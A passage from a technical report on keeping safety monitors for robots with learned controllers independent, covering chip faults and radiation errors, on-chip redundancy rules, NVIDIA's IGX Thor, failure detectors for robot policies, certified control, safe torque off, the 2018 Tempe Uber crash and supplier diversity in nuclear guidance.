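Without such checks, a faulty chip can return a wrong result while the program appears to run normally. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centers had manufacturing defects that factory tests had missed. The industry expects at most 500. About 1,000 chips per million silently corrupted data, with rates ranging from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms.

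CPUs known to corrupt data produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing, or about one every 1,200 hours. Defective AI accelerators that Google checked during real training produced about one every 1,100 hours.

If robot chips were similar, about one robot in a fleet of 1,000 would have a main processor that silently corrupts data. Running around the clock, that processor would produce about seven wrong outputs a year. Most would probably be harmless, but that one robot would account for nearly all the fleet's errors. A few days of testing might not identify it. On one of Google's server platforms, such tests before deployment found only 12% of the machines later known to be defective. Some chips also pass every test at first and develop faults in service.

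A second chip protects the monitor against most of these errors. If defects occur independently, about one robot in a million would have two chips that corrupt data. On a shared chip, a safety island with its own cores would also avoid many of these defects, but partitions that take turns on one core would all be exposed to that core's defects.

Radiation can also cause errors in a healthy chip. According to Meany, IEC 61508 gives a rate of 1,000 FIT (failures per billion hours) per MB for bit flips in memory. A monitor with 4 MB of unprotected memory would then have 4 × 10⁻⁶ bit flips per hour. The standard grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, with each level ten times stricter than the one below. A SIL 3 function may fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Not every bit flip is dangerous, but the bit-flip rate is 40 times that limit, so a monitor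 at this level needs some memory protection.

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) recorded how such errors appear in a running AI system. They placed a small computer in a proton beam. Its main chip contained both a processor running Linux and the circuits for a neural network, which repeatedly classified the same ten images in blocks of 100.

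In one block, the first 61 answers were correct, but the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. The program kept running and returned an answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds, and neither the system log nor the power readings showed a problem. A memory test had found nothing, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory and ran before the classifications began. The observation ended when the computer reloaded the accelerator, as it did after every block.

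The 39 wrong answers took about 0.9 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second would travel almost 1.4 meters. A watchdog would not have reacted, because every answer came on time. In the whole experiment, Memon and colleagues recorded two episodes of wrong answers and seven interruptions. A watchdog could have detected the interruptions, but detecting wrong answers requires another check, such as regularly giving the network an image whose correct label the monitor already has.

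All nine events began under a wide beam that covered the main chip, the memory and surrounding circuits, and none occurred under a narrower beam aimed at the main chip. The memory is a plausible cause because it had no error correction. Memon and colleagues do not conclude that it was responsible, because the wide beam always came later in the experiment, after the board had absorbed radiation. The beam was far more intense than natural radiation on the ground, so the number of events can't be used to estimate how often a warehouse robot would have them.

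Errors inside a GPU are often more complicated than one flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports on simulated faults in a commercial GPU design, using more than three million hours of simulator time. Most of the bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, and wrong values appeared at regular intervals among calculations that the GPU ran in parallel. Tests that flip one random bit at a time may therefore misrepresent how a robot's neural network would behave on a faulty GPU. Error-correcting memory does not detect mistakes in the GPU's arithmetic, because it stores the wrong number with valid check bits.

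### Annex E and two channels on one chip

Safety standards often require two *channels*, each able to carry out the safety function if the other fails. Annex E of IEC 61508-2, the standard's part on hardware, sets conditions for putting two identical channels on one chip. IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, supported the proposal behind them. IFA's *Safety microcontrollers growing in popularity* (2012) lists the most important:

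- Each channel occupies its own block of the chip, with strict physical separation between them.
- The power supply of one block must not affect the other. A separate supply for each block is one way to achieve this.
- Each channel has a *diagnostic coverage* of at least 60%. This is the share of its dangerous hardware faults that its self-tests detect, not the share of hazards that a monitor averts. The tests must also respond if a defect heats the chip.
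- There is a minimum distance between the blocks.
- The supply lines run symmetrically, and connections to the blocks do not cross.

The temperature requirement matters because distance alone cannot keep heat from reaching the other channel. Designers generally must also analyze possible common-cause failures before using the technique. The annex covers only digital chips.

According to Meany, designers can claim sufficient separation if the chip's beta factor, the share of faults that disable both channels, is below 25%. The standard's tables for other equipment use values such as 1%, 5% or 10%.

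In the earlier relay example, with 10⁻⁷ hidden faults per hour and a yearly test, a single relay would be out of action for 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ of the time. Two channels with the same fault rate and a beta factor (β) of 25% would both be out of action for 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of the time, only a fourfold improvement. With a β of 2%, the improvement would be almost fiftyfold.

According to IFA, conservative safety engineering rules out on-chip redundancy where risks are particularly high, because it is hard to be sure enough that nothing will disable both channels. With the same figures and a β of 25%, shared causes alone would disable both channels at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, above the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. Meany is also not convinced that a single chip can support a claim above SIL 3. This restriction rarely affects robots, since SIL 4 is for systems such as railways and nuclear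 plants, where one failure can hurt hundreds of people.

A more important limitation for robots with learned controllers, which Meany points out, is that the annex appears to be written for paired cores. It gives no guidance on channels with different designs, or on a circuit and the on-chip diagnostics that check it. A safety island monitoring a GPU is closer to these cases than to a pair of identical cores. Annex E can support the claim that two cores inside the island are sufficiently separate, but it offers much less support for the claim that the island is independent of the GPU.

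The third edition of IEC 61508-2 may address this, but it is not yet out, so the 2010 edition still applies. Voting on the new edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC (2026). It moves the rules for chips to a new document, Part 2-1, and introduces requirements on common-cause failures in Annex E, so "Annex E" may soon refer to different rules. exida describes the new part as more than 100 pages long, with "a new approach to analyzing on-chip redundancy", and gives the planned publication date as late 2026 or early 2027. Neither IEC nor exida gives the new SIL limits, so it is unclear whether the restriction at the highest risks will remain.

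### NVIDIA's IGX Thor

NVIDIA's IGX Thor robot computer combines several degrees of separation. The Thor chip has 14 main CPU cores, a GPU and other accelerators, which share 128 gigabytes of memory. A hypervisor can divide the main computer between Linux, for the AI, and QNX, a real-time operating system for safety functions. The safety island has its own power rail, clocks, inputs and outputs. The safety microcontroller is on the carrier board that the Thor module plugs into. It monitors the system for faults and triggers a response.

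For random hardware faults, NVIDIA says the Thor chip meets the requirements of ASIL B, the second-lowest of four levels on the car industry's scale, and is "compatible" with SIL 2. It says the island reaches SIL 3. The chip's development process, which is meant to prevent systematic faults, is said to comply with ASIL D, the highest car level, and to be compatible with SIL 3.

The difference matters to a robot maker who wants to use two Thor chips. In Meany's notation, Thor would be a "SIL 2/3" part, meaning SIL 2 for random faults and SIL 3 for systematic ones. Two such chips in parallel can support a SIL 3 function. If Thor were only SIL 2 for systematic faults, a second chip would not raise the pair to SIL 3, because both chips could contain the same design error. The SIL 3 process makes such errors less likely but does not rule them out.

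NVIDIA's public documents leave several questions about separation open:

| Subject | What NVIDIA states | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the island | "Physically isolated" from the main computer | Its distance from the GPU, and any estimate of shared causes |
| The island's processors | A "redundant set" with onboard memory | Whether they run as paired cores, and how much fits in their memory |
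| Power and clocks | Separate power rail and clocks for the island | Whether the same converter or crystal supplies both sides |
| Main memory | Error correction, and hardware that restricts access | Whether safety programs have guaranteed bandwidth |
| Safety microcontroller | Separate chip on the carrier board | Whether it can stop the robot if the whole Thor chip fails |

NVIDIA offers an application note, available under a nondisclosure agreement, on using IGX in safety systems, so robot makers may be able to get some of these answers. The answer to the last question also depends on how they wire the robot. NVIDIA describes the island as part of the Thor chip, so "physically isolated" cannot mean a separate piece of silicon. An overheating GPU or a crack across the die could still affect the island.

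The hardware restrictions on memory access can stop the GPU from overwriting the monitor's data, but they don't prevent contention, because a GPU that reads only its own data can still use most of the memory bandwidth. Contention affects safety software in the QNX partition more than software that runs entirely in the island's memory.

NVIDIA also suggests pairing different processors to reach a higher integrity level, for example the GPU with the main CPU, or the main CPU with the island's CPU. Their different designs make it less likely that one design error will affect both. But both processors in each pair are on the Thor chip, so they share its heat and package. Annex E gives no guidance for channels with different designs, so a robot maker who relies on such a pair needs a specific analysis of its common causes of failure. The island's SIL 3 rating does not include this analysis, and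 it does not cover detections that reach the island from a neural network on the GPU.

### Two safety channels on two chips

Another approach is to put the two safety channels on separate chips from the start. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) explains that the international standard for industrial robots requires that no single fault in the safety-related parts disable the safety function. The company's three layouts, mentioned earlier, start from a robot controller that already has one processor for computing and another for communication. Even the layout with no extra chips runs one safety channel in each processor, so the channels are on separate silicon. If the computing processor overheats, the robot loses its controller and one safety channel, but the channel in the communication processor can still stop the robot. This protection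 is weaker if both processors are the same model, because one design error can then disable both channels.

The IGX Thor most resembles the layout with one safety channel inside a main processor and one on an extra chip. It fully matches that layout only if the robot maker programs the safety microcontroller to carry out the whole safety function. If the microcontroller only reports faults in the Thor chip, the robot has one safety channel and a device that checks it. One of NVIDIA's example designs is for a "single-channel safety function".

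Using more chips also means more hardware failures. Meany calculates that two chips with half a million transistors each have a combined failure rate of 140 FIT, compared with 80 FIT for a single chip with a million. In a fleet of 1,000 robots working around the clock, that is about 1.2 failures a year instead of 0.7. With two channels, though, most of these failures disable only one and leave the other able to stop the robot. Far larger chips will have different rates, but for small ones the benefit of separate silicon seems to outweigh the extra stops.

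Space and computing power are stronger objections. Nesti and colleagues chose a single chip because many robots have little room for a second computer. A microcontroller is small enough to fit almost anywhere, and its different design protects it from errors in the main processor. It can check whether a joint is moving too fast or a signal is late, but it cannot run a large neural network, so to detect people it needs either results from the main chip or a sensor simple enough to read directly.

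## Separate sensors, data and a separate way to stop the motors

A safety microcontroller can have its own power, clock and chip and still depend on the learned controller to detect what is around the robot and to stop the motors. If it gets its list of nearby people from the controller's person detector, it will miss everyone the detector misses. Self-tests, watchdogs and paired cores will not catch this error, because no hardware has failed. If the microcontroller stops the robot by sending a request to the controller's software, a frozen controller will not respond.

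### What the monitor reads

A monitor can take its data from several stages of the controller's work. *Raw sensor data* are measurements such as camera pixels or lidar distances. *Perception output* is the controller's interpretation of them, such as "box, 2 meters ahead". *Internal features* are the activations inside the controller's neural network.

Suppose a technician kneels in front of a warehouse robot and the controller mistakes the technician for a box it is allowed to push aside. The table shows what the monitor could do in that case.

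| The monitor reads | Can it detect the mistake? | Other faults it shares with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sensor | Yes, if its method differs from the controller's | Dust or darkness that defeats both sensors; interference between them |
| The controller's raw sensor data | Yes, if it interprets the data differently | A dirty lens, a loose cable or a frozen image |
| The controller's perception output | No, it also receives "box" | All of the above, and every other error of perception |
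| The controller's internal features | Only if the scene produces unusual features | All of the above, and a crash of the network |

A separate sensor does not guarantee good coverage. The lidar monitor in the driving experiment had its own sensor and still missed a larger share of crashes as the controller improved. But sharing data with the controller limits even a perfectly programmed monitor.

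### Detectors that read the controller's internal features

Reading internal features is attractive because the network has already completed the difficult image processing. *SAFE* (2025) showed that the features inside vision–language–action policies differ between successful and failed attempts at a task, so a small program can learn to recognize failures from them.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combined two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the network's current state is. If f is the list of features in the last layer, the detector computes

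d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where μ is the average of the features that the training data produced and Σ describes how they vary. For a single feature that usually strays about 1 unit from its average, a deviation of 4 units gives d² = 16.

The other signal is conflict between successive plans. The policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first part and then plans again, so each plan overlaps with the next. For the same moment, one plan might move the hand left and the next might move it right. If such conflicts persist, they suggest that the robot is failing at its task. The detector raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its threshold.

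Seligmann and colleagues tested the detector with two policies on six real tasks, such as stacking blocks. On a scale where 1 means it can catch every failure without a false alarm, it scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with the policy X-VLA, and between 0.63 and 0.96 with the larger π0.5. It added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step and needed no examples of failures to train.

The detector can miss failures in which the features and plans both look normal, such as when the robot confidently ignores an instruction. It may also miss the kneeling technician: if the network processes the technician much as it would a box, d² stays small and the robot's plans stay consistent. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the detector alone around people. Their scores also measure failed tasks, not danger, so a robot arm that stacks its blocks correctly but hits someone's hand on the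 way counts as having completed its task.

Detectors of this kind can also do worse on tasks they were not trained on. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares one of the *SAFE* detectors with its own, which ignores the policy's internal features and uses only its commands, measuring how much successive plans disagree and how large the commanded movements are. The scores below use only the first quarter of each simulated attempt. They give the chance, in percent, that the detector rates a random failed attempt as more suspicious than a random successful one, so guessing would score 50.

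| Policy | *SAFE* detector, familiar tasks | *SAFE* detector, new tasks | ActProbe, familiar tasks | ActProbe, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 77.3 | 58.9 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA | 80.9 | 67.9 | 76.3 | 73.8 |
| GR00T | 74.2 | 61.5 | 77.4 | 76.3 |
| π0.5 | 73.7 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 73.8 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the behavior of the policy, so a detector that uses them learns what the training scenes looked like. Their own detector has only about 24,000 parameters and needs no access to the network, so it could probably run on a separate small processor. It still depends on the controller's commands, and a smooth, confident movement towards the technician triggers neither of its signals. With scores in the seventies, it is better suited to calling for human help than to protecting people.

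### Making the controller supply evidence

In *Certified Control*, the MIT project on self-driving cars, Chow, Richmond and colleagues argue against the obvious alternative, a simple monitor that interprets the sensor data itself. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of normal conditions, and they think a monitor with its own perception cannot do all three.

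Snowflakes, for example, reflect lidar beams, so a simple rule that brakes when enough reflections are close will either brake for snow or ignore a motorcycle that fills only a small part of the view. Software that filters out the snow would solve this but make the monitor too complex to verify.

They therefore leave the filtering to the controller and have the monitor check the result. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but cannot alter or invent any. To drive straight ahead, the car goes through these steps:

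1. The controller discards the lidar points that it takes for snow and selects others from beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that nothing blocked the beam on its way there.
2. It sends the monitor a *certificate* containing these points and the proposed action.
3. The monitor checks that the points cover the whole lane and that no horizontal gap between them is too wide.
4. If the certificate passes, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor blocks it or substitutes a safer one.

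Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car. The monitor accepted the certificate when the road ahead was clear, with paper confetti as snow. They then used plastic cables as fallen branches and made the controller wrongly discard the reflections from them. The monitor rejected the certificate because the cables left a gap in the evidence. The monitor had 82 lines of code, and the controller's side had 2,231.

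This protects against the mistake with the kneeling technician. Whether the controller takes the technician for a box or for snow, no beam passes through a human body, so there is no evidence that the space the technician occupies is empty.

The monitor still depends on accurate sensor readings. If lidar beams pass through a glass door and reflect off the wall behind it, the controller can assemble a valid certificate for driving into the door. Chow and colleagues note that thin horizontal objects, such as the arm of a parking barrier, can fall between the rows of the scan. In a warehouse, the scan might also miss the raised forks of a forklift. The signature must also cover the time of each reading, or a controller stuck on an old scan could keep submitting it.

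The method assumes that designers can specify what evidence would show that an action is safe. Chow and colleagues contrast this with networks that go directly from sensor readings to commands. A humanoid with such a network would need a separate program to collect the evidence. It is also unclear what evidence to use when the robot has to touch things, because an empty path is then the wrong criterion.

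### Borrowing part of the controller's perception

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor its own perception but also lets it use one result from the controller. It builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, in which a self-driving car's monitor runs a simple lidar algorithm. The algorithm is proven to detect every obstacle at least kx + b tall at a distance x, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this, designers can calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

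This monitor is safe but overcautious, because it also brakes for obstacles in the next lane. In the new design, the monitor gets the lane positions from the controller. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in a neighboring lane, and ignores the rest.

Safety standards usually forbid a monitor to use unverified results from machine learning. Bansal and colleagues allow it if the function that produces the results neither sends data to the function whose errors the monitor guards against nor receives data from it. The monitor may use lane detection, for example, because the obstacle detector does not use its results. Errors in a program that prepares images for the obstacle detector could mislead both the detector and the monitor, so the monitor may not use that program's results.

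In simulation, the controller was made to fail to detect a stationary obstacle, and each test was run ten times. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unmonitored car hit it every time, while both monitors prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car completed its route in seven of ten runs with the new monitor and one of ten with the old monitor.

The monitor can also send data to the controller. In a separate simulation, it sent obstacle positions so the controller could plan a new route, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. Sending this data adds little risk because the monitor also checks the new plan.

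Borrowing the lanes is harder to justify. The rule prevents errors in one function from spreading to the other, but it allows both to depend on the same data. In the experiment, a single neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar readings. The two functions satisfy the rule, but their failures are not statistically independent. Low sun could hide an obstacle and shift the lane markings at the same time, and the monitor might then dismiss the obstacle as being in the next lane.

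Suppose that both are wrong at once. Let a be the probability that the lane error alone causes an accident, b the probability that the missed obstacle does so if the monitor fails to act, and c the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. In the model that Bansal and colleagues use, the probability of an accident is a with the old monitor and

a + bc − abc

with the new one. If a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and c = 0.5, it rises from 10% to about 50%. Without any monitor it would be 91%.

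Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and exclude such double failures from their guarantee. They argue that a car with wrong lane positions is dangerous anyway, like a car with broken brakes. But the figures above are an invented example, and the real increase in risk depends on c and on how often the two errors coincide. They measured neither in their experiments, because they assumed correct lane detection throughout.

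The main difference from certified control is that this monitor does not check the information it borrows. The two approaches could be combined, since Chow and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether the two lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed camera image. But each check took 0.18 seconds and the monitor rejected faded markings, so a combined system would lose some of the seven completed routes.

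### Safe torque off and safety messages

A monitor that detects a hazard also needs a way to stop the motors that does not run through the controller. In many industrial robots, this path ends in a motor drive function called *safe torque off*. The motor in a typical robot joint keeps turning only while the drive switches transistors on and off in the right order. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, usually through two separate circuits, so the motor cannot produce torque, regardless of what the drive's software commands. Like the relay with a spring, the drive permits motion only while it receives power from the monitor's side, so a cut cable also stops the robot.

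Safe torque off does not brake the motor, so a fast arm keeps moving for a moment and a raised arm still needs its spring brakes to hold it up. Designers therefore often use safe torque off to end a category 1 stop like Digit's, blocking the transistors after a fixed time even if the slowdown has failed.

Robots with many joints may send safety signals over the same network that carries the controller's commands. Safety protocols make this acceptable by treating the network as unreliable. Each message carries a sequence number, an address and a checksum, and the receiver has its own timer. If a message arrives damaged, out of order or late, the receiver stops the motor itself. NVIDIA lists a partner that supplies one such protocol, Fail Safe over EtherCAT (FSoE), for NVIDIA robot computers.

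A robot stops more reliably if its monitor must keep sending permission to move than if the monitor only sends an order to stop. Suppose the monitor sends permission every 10 milliseconds, and each drive begins to stop its motor after 30 milliseconds without a message. If the controller floods the network and blocks these messages, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second travels up to 4.5 cm before its drives react. If the monitor sends a message only when it detects danger, the same flood can block the order to stop, and the robot keeps moving.

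A protocol cannot verify that a message is true. If a monitor wrongly classifies the path as clear, the permission still arrives on time with a valid checksum.

### A verified monitor on a shared computer

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a monitor for a four-wheeled robot meant to inspect nuclear sites, and formally verified parts of it. The robot uses ROS, a common software framework in which separate programs exchange messages. The monitor must stop the robot when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The controller was a standard navigation program, not a learned one. The stop works as follows:

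1. A program on the controller's side converts the three-dimensional lidar scan into a flat one.
2. The monitor, a separate Java program, reads the flat scan and sends a stop signal if any reading is below 5 cm.
3. An "interceptor" program passes speed commands from the controller to the wheels. After a stop signal, it replaces them with zero.

The monitor stopped the robot repeatedly in simulation. In the laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles around, sometimes while the robot was driving, and the monitor stopped the robot every time an obstacle came too close.

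All these programs ran on the same computer and used the same lidar. Benjumea and colleagues say a final version should use separate computers and sensors. The different programming languages give some protection against shared software mistakes, but both systems fail if the computer crashes. Neither can detect a tabletop that the conversion to a flat scan leaves out.

The stop signal has the weakness described above. According to Benjumea and colleagues, the interceptor resumes forwarding commands when it receives no new stop signals. If the Java program crashes, it sends no stop signals, so the interceptor can't distinguish a crashed monitor from a clear path.

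The proofs cover less than the phrase "verified monitor" suggests. One shows that whenever the monitor registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. But the monitor records "stopped" immediately after sending the stop signal, without measuring the wheels, so the proof would hold even if the robot kept moving. The proof also sets no time limit, because the verification tool could not express one. At half a meter per second, the robot travels 5 cm for every tenth of a second of delay.

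Another proof shows that the interceptor replaces every command with zero while a stop request is active. The proof uses a simplified model of the interceptor that leaves out the messaging. In this model, a stop request lasts until another message cancels it, so the proof does not cover the return to normal driving when the signals end.

### When the controller can overrule the monitor

Even a monitor with its own sensors and stop path gives little protection if the controller can overrule it. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a common way designers allow this without noticing. The designers assume that a faulty controller will fall silent, either because its self-tests detect the fault or because its *heartbeat*, a regular signal that shows it is running, stops. The monitor takes over only when that happens, so the controller's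 commands go through as long as it appears healthy.

But a timer in the controller's computer can keep sending the heartbeat after much of the other software has crashed. Passing a self-test shows at best that the controller is working as designed, and the design may be unsafe. Koopman and colleagues therefore classify such a controller as safety-critical, like any doer that can override its checker.

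NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, the design that mutes a forklift's onboard safety system inside a trailer, has a less obvious form of this problem. According to NVIDIA, the AI perception system turns what it detects into events, such as a person entering the loading area. An integrator combines events from several cameras, forwards only high-confidence ones and discards any that arrive too late. The decision program, which runs on the safety island, applies fixed rules to these events and can mute the onboard protection, stop the forklift or change its speed.

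NVIDIA points out that cameras around a building can cover areas that walls and loads hide from the robot's own sensors. This would be a clear gain if the blueprint could only add stops, because the onboard sensors could still detect a person the AI missed. Muting the onboard system removes that protection. Suppose the AI misses one person in 100 and the onboard sensors miss one in 1,000. If both are active and fail independently, they miss one person in 100,000. While the onboard system is muted, one person in 100 is missed.

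The safety island does not improve that figure. Even if its processors apply the rules perfectly, the rules keep the onboard protection off when no event arrives. The integrator's filters can make this worse. A high confidence threshold prevents needless stops but may also block the event for a worker half hidden behind a pallet. If the integrator discards a late event, the system may miss the worker's arrival unless the delay itself turns the onboard protection back on. The blueprint's monitor for blocked cameras and unfamiliar images may not help, because a detector can miss a person in an ordinary image.

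NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* states that the blueprint uses a perception feed but does not implement one. A customer therefore needs separate evidence for the perception system, measured with the cameras and lighting at its own site. TÜV Rheinland, a certification company, has inspected the safety concept for trailer loading, but NVIDIA's announcement does not report how often the system misses people. A light curtain across the entrance to the loading area would reduce the dependence on AI if the decision program turned the onboard protection back on whenever someone crossed the curtain.

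### The disabled brakes in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The SUV had left the factory with an automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system drove. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds:

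| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The system classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict her path. |
| 1.2 | The system recognized an emergency and began a one-second delay, meant to prevent hard braking after false alarms. |
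| 0.2 | The delay ended. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0 | The SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour. |

The SUV covered about 19 meters during the delay. The system was also designed not to brake hard if it could no longer prevent the collision. Even without the delay and this rule, it could have done little in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching that braking limit would have taken 7/5 = 1.4 seconds.

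Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. Automatic braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact. The SUV avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. In most cases it only had to slow down, which gave her time to get out of its path.

Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of movements, not according to how likely each was, and assumed ideal sensors, so these results do not mean that she had an 85% chance of escaping. The SUV was also traveling at about 43 miles per hour, the upper limit for Volvo's pedestrian braking. But when the British test center Thatcham Research repeated the situation on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly. The NTSB concluded that switching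 off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching it off. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and the SUV's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Although the two systems had separate sensors, they could still interfere with each other through their radar signals and the brakes they shared.

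The remaining monitor was the person in the driver's seat. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier. This operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The driving system did not alert her until a second after it detected the emergency, 0.2 seconds before the crash.

Both technical problems were solvable. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months later, it had changed its radar frequencies and kept Volvo's braking active. Uber and Volvo had also agreed on which system takes priority when both send emergency braking commands. According to the NTSB, the priority depends on the circumstances. If Uber's system ever takes priority when Volvo's would brake harder, the controller can still override its monitor.

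## Separate suppliers

In Tempe, Uber's driving system and Volvo's automatic braking came from different companies, but their radars and a shared brake module still coupled them. Conversely, a controller and a monitor with separate chips, sensors and stop paths can have a *supplier coupling*, meaning that they contain the same mistake because one company supplied part of both. That part may be a finished product, such as a chip, or something the robot maker never sees, such as the *compiler* that translated a programmer's code into machine instructions.

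| What both systems use | Mistake that can reach both | What would remove the coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | A circuit that gives wrong results for rare inputs | A chip with a different design |
| Licensed processor core | The same kind of error, in chips of several brands | A core from another designer |
| Compiler or software library | Correct code becomes a faulty program | A different compiler or library |
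| Operating system | A timer overflows, or an urgent task waits too long | A different operating system, or none |
| Training data or base model | People in some postures are missing from the images | Other data, or a method that needs no training |
| Software updates | A faulty release arrives on both in one night | Updates on different days |
| Production batch | Weak solder joints or contaminated chips | Parts from another batch |

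The last two rows don't require a second supplier, only some planning by the robot maker and the operator.

Wood and colleagues' review of common-cause failures includes a design fault in Intel's Pentium chip. Early Pentiums divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, so two affected chips would have given the same wrong answer.

### Two brands with the same core

Many chipmakers license processor cores from Arm and build them into their own chips. A robot's controller and monitor can therefore run on different brands of chip that contain the same Arm core. Each chipmaker adds its own memory, clock circuits and input pins, so a mistake in those parts affects only the controller or only the monitor.

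Although the two chips carry different brands, they share a supplier, Arm, and a mistake in its core affects both. In some versions of Arm's Cortex-A53, which several brands have used, a multiply-and-add instruction could give a wrong result after certain memory instructions. Compilers can avoid that sequence, but only if the programmers switch on the right option. The two teams may also use the same compiler, because the choice of compiler depends on the type of core, not the brand of chip.

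Preckshot's 1994 guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, describes a more extreme case, in which two suppliers buy the same circuit boards from one manufacturer, relabel them and sell them. Preckshot considers using different types of processor much stronger protection, partly because programmers must then use different compilers. Even then, both processors may run the same operating system, and an error in it can disable both systems however good the rest of their software is.

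### How US nuclear guidance ranks a second manufacturer

Preckshot's guide helps engineers decide whether two reactor protection systems are different enough that one mistake is unlikely to defeat both. It distinguishes six kinds of diversity:

- *Design*: different technologies, such as analog circuits and a digital computer.
- *Equipment*: different manufacturers or models.
- *Function*: different physical actions, such as inserting control rods and adding boron.
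- *Human*: different companies, managers, engineers or testers.
- *Signal*: measurements of different quantities, such as pressure and neutron flux.
- *Software*: different algorithms, timing, operating systems or programming languages.

For equipment, Preckshot ranks the options from most to least effective:

1. Different manufacturers with fundamentally different designs
2. One manufacturer with fundamentally different designs
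3. Different manufacturers making the same design
4. Different versions of the same design

A second design is therefore worth more than a second brand, even if one company makes both designs. Preckshot ranks using a different programming language last among the software options because modern languages are so similar. By that standard, the Safe-ROS monitor gained little just from being written in Java.

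In Preckshot's scheme, two systems that use different computers from different manufacturers count as diverse only if they also differ in their software, or in their functions and signals. According to the National Academies, the NRC accepts digital systems that do the same job if different vendors supply them. A draft Canadian guide warned that using software for similar functions can undermine design diversity, and recommended different functions, sensors and timing as well.

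Plant operators found Preckshot's method hard to apply because it did not specify how much diversity was enough. In 2010, the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* added a scoring method. It splits equipment diversity into manufacturer and processing equipment, for a total of seven kinds of diversity. Each kind has a weight based on how often 15 systems and published positions used it, and each option within a kind has a weight based on Preckshot's ranking. An option's points are the product of these two weights, multiplied by 100. The table shows the highest-ranked option of each kind.

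| Kind of diversity | Weight | Highest-ranked option | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.000 | Different technologies | 50 |
| Signal | 0.867 | Different quantities, measured by different physical effects | 43 |
| Function | 0.600 | Different physical mechanisms | 30 |
| Software or other logic | 0.733 | Different algorithms and program structure | 29 |
| Human | 0.683 | Different design companies | 27 |
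| Processing equipment | 0.644 | Different processor architectures | 26 |
| Manufacturer | 0.250 | Different manufacturers with different designs | 10 |

A design can earn points for several options of each kind. The suggested threshold is 271 points, the average for the 15 cases. Using different manufacturers for the same design earns only 5 points.

The low weight for manufacturers comes partly from how the NRC calculated it. The NRC divided the number of times the 15 cases used each kind of diversity by the number of times they could have used it. For manufacturers, it assumed that a design could use all four options at once, so 15 uses gave 15/(15 × 4) = 0.25. But two parts come either from one manufacturer or from two, so a pair of parts normally fits only one option. For technologies, the NRC allowed for this and counted one option per design, which gave 15/(15 × 1) = 1. Treating manufacturers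 the same way would quadruple their weight. The weights also rest on the assumption that the measures engineers use most often are the most effective.

Preckshot's ranking does not depend on this calculation and applies to robots too. A robot maker who must buy both chips from one company can still choose different processor designs. Preckshot's rule that diversity does not replace independence also applies to robots, since two very different computers can still share a power supply.

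The scores are less useful for robots. The NRC excluded two NASA systems and four aircraft systems when it set the scoring weights, partly because limits on size and mass restricted their choices, and most robots have similar limits. The guidance also has no category for training data, so a controller and a monitor trained on the same images could still score well.

### When the monitor is also a learned model

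Buying the monitor's neural network from another company does not guarantee that it was trained differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI-written software, found that vendors use overlapping public data, common base models and common test suites, so it calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence. Robot models also overlap. OpenVLA and π0 come from different groups, but both process images with SigLIP, a Google network that each group trained further.

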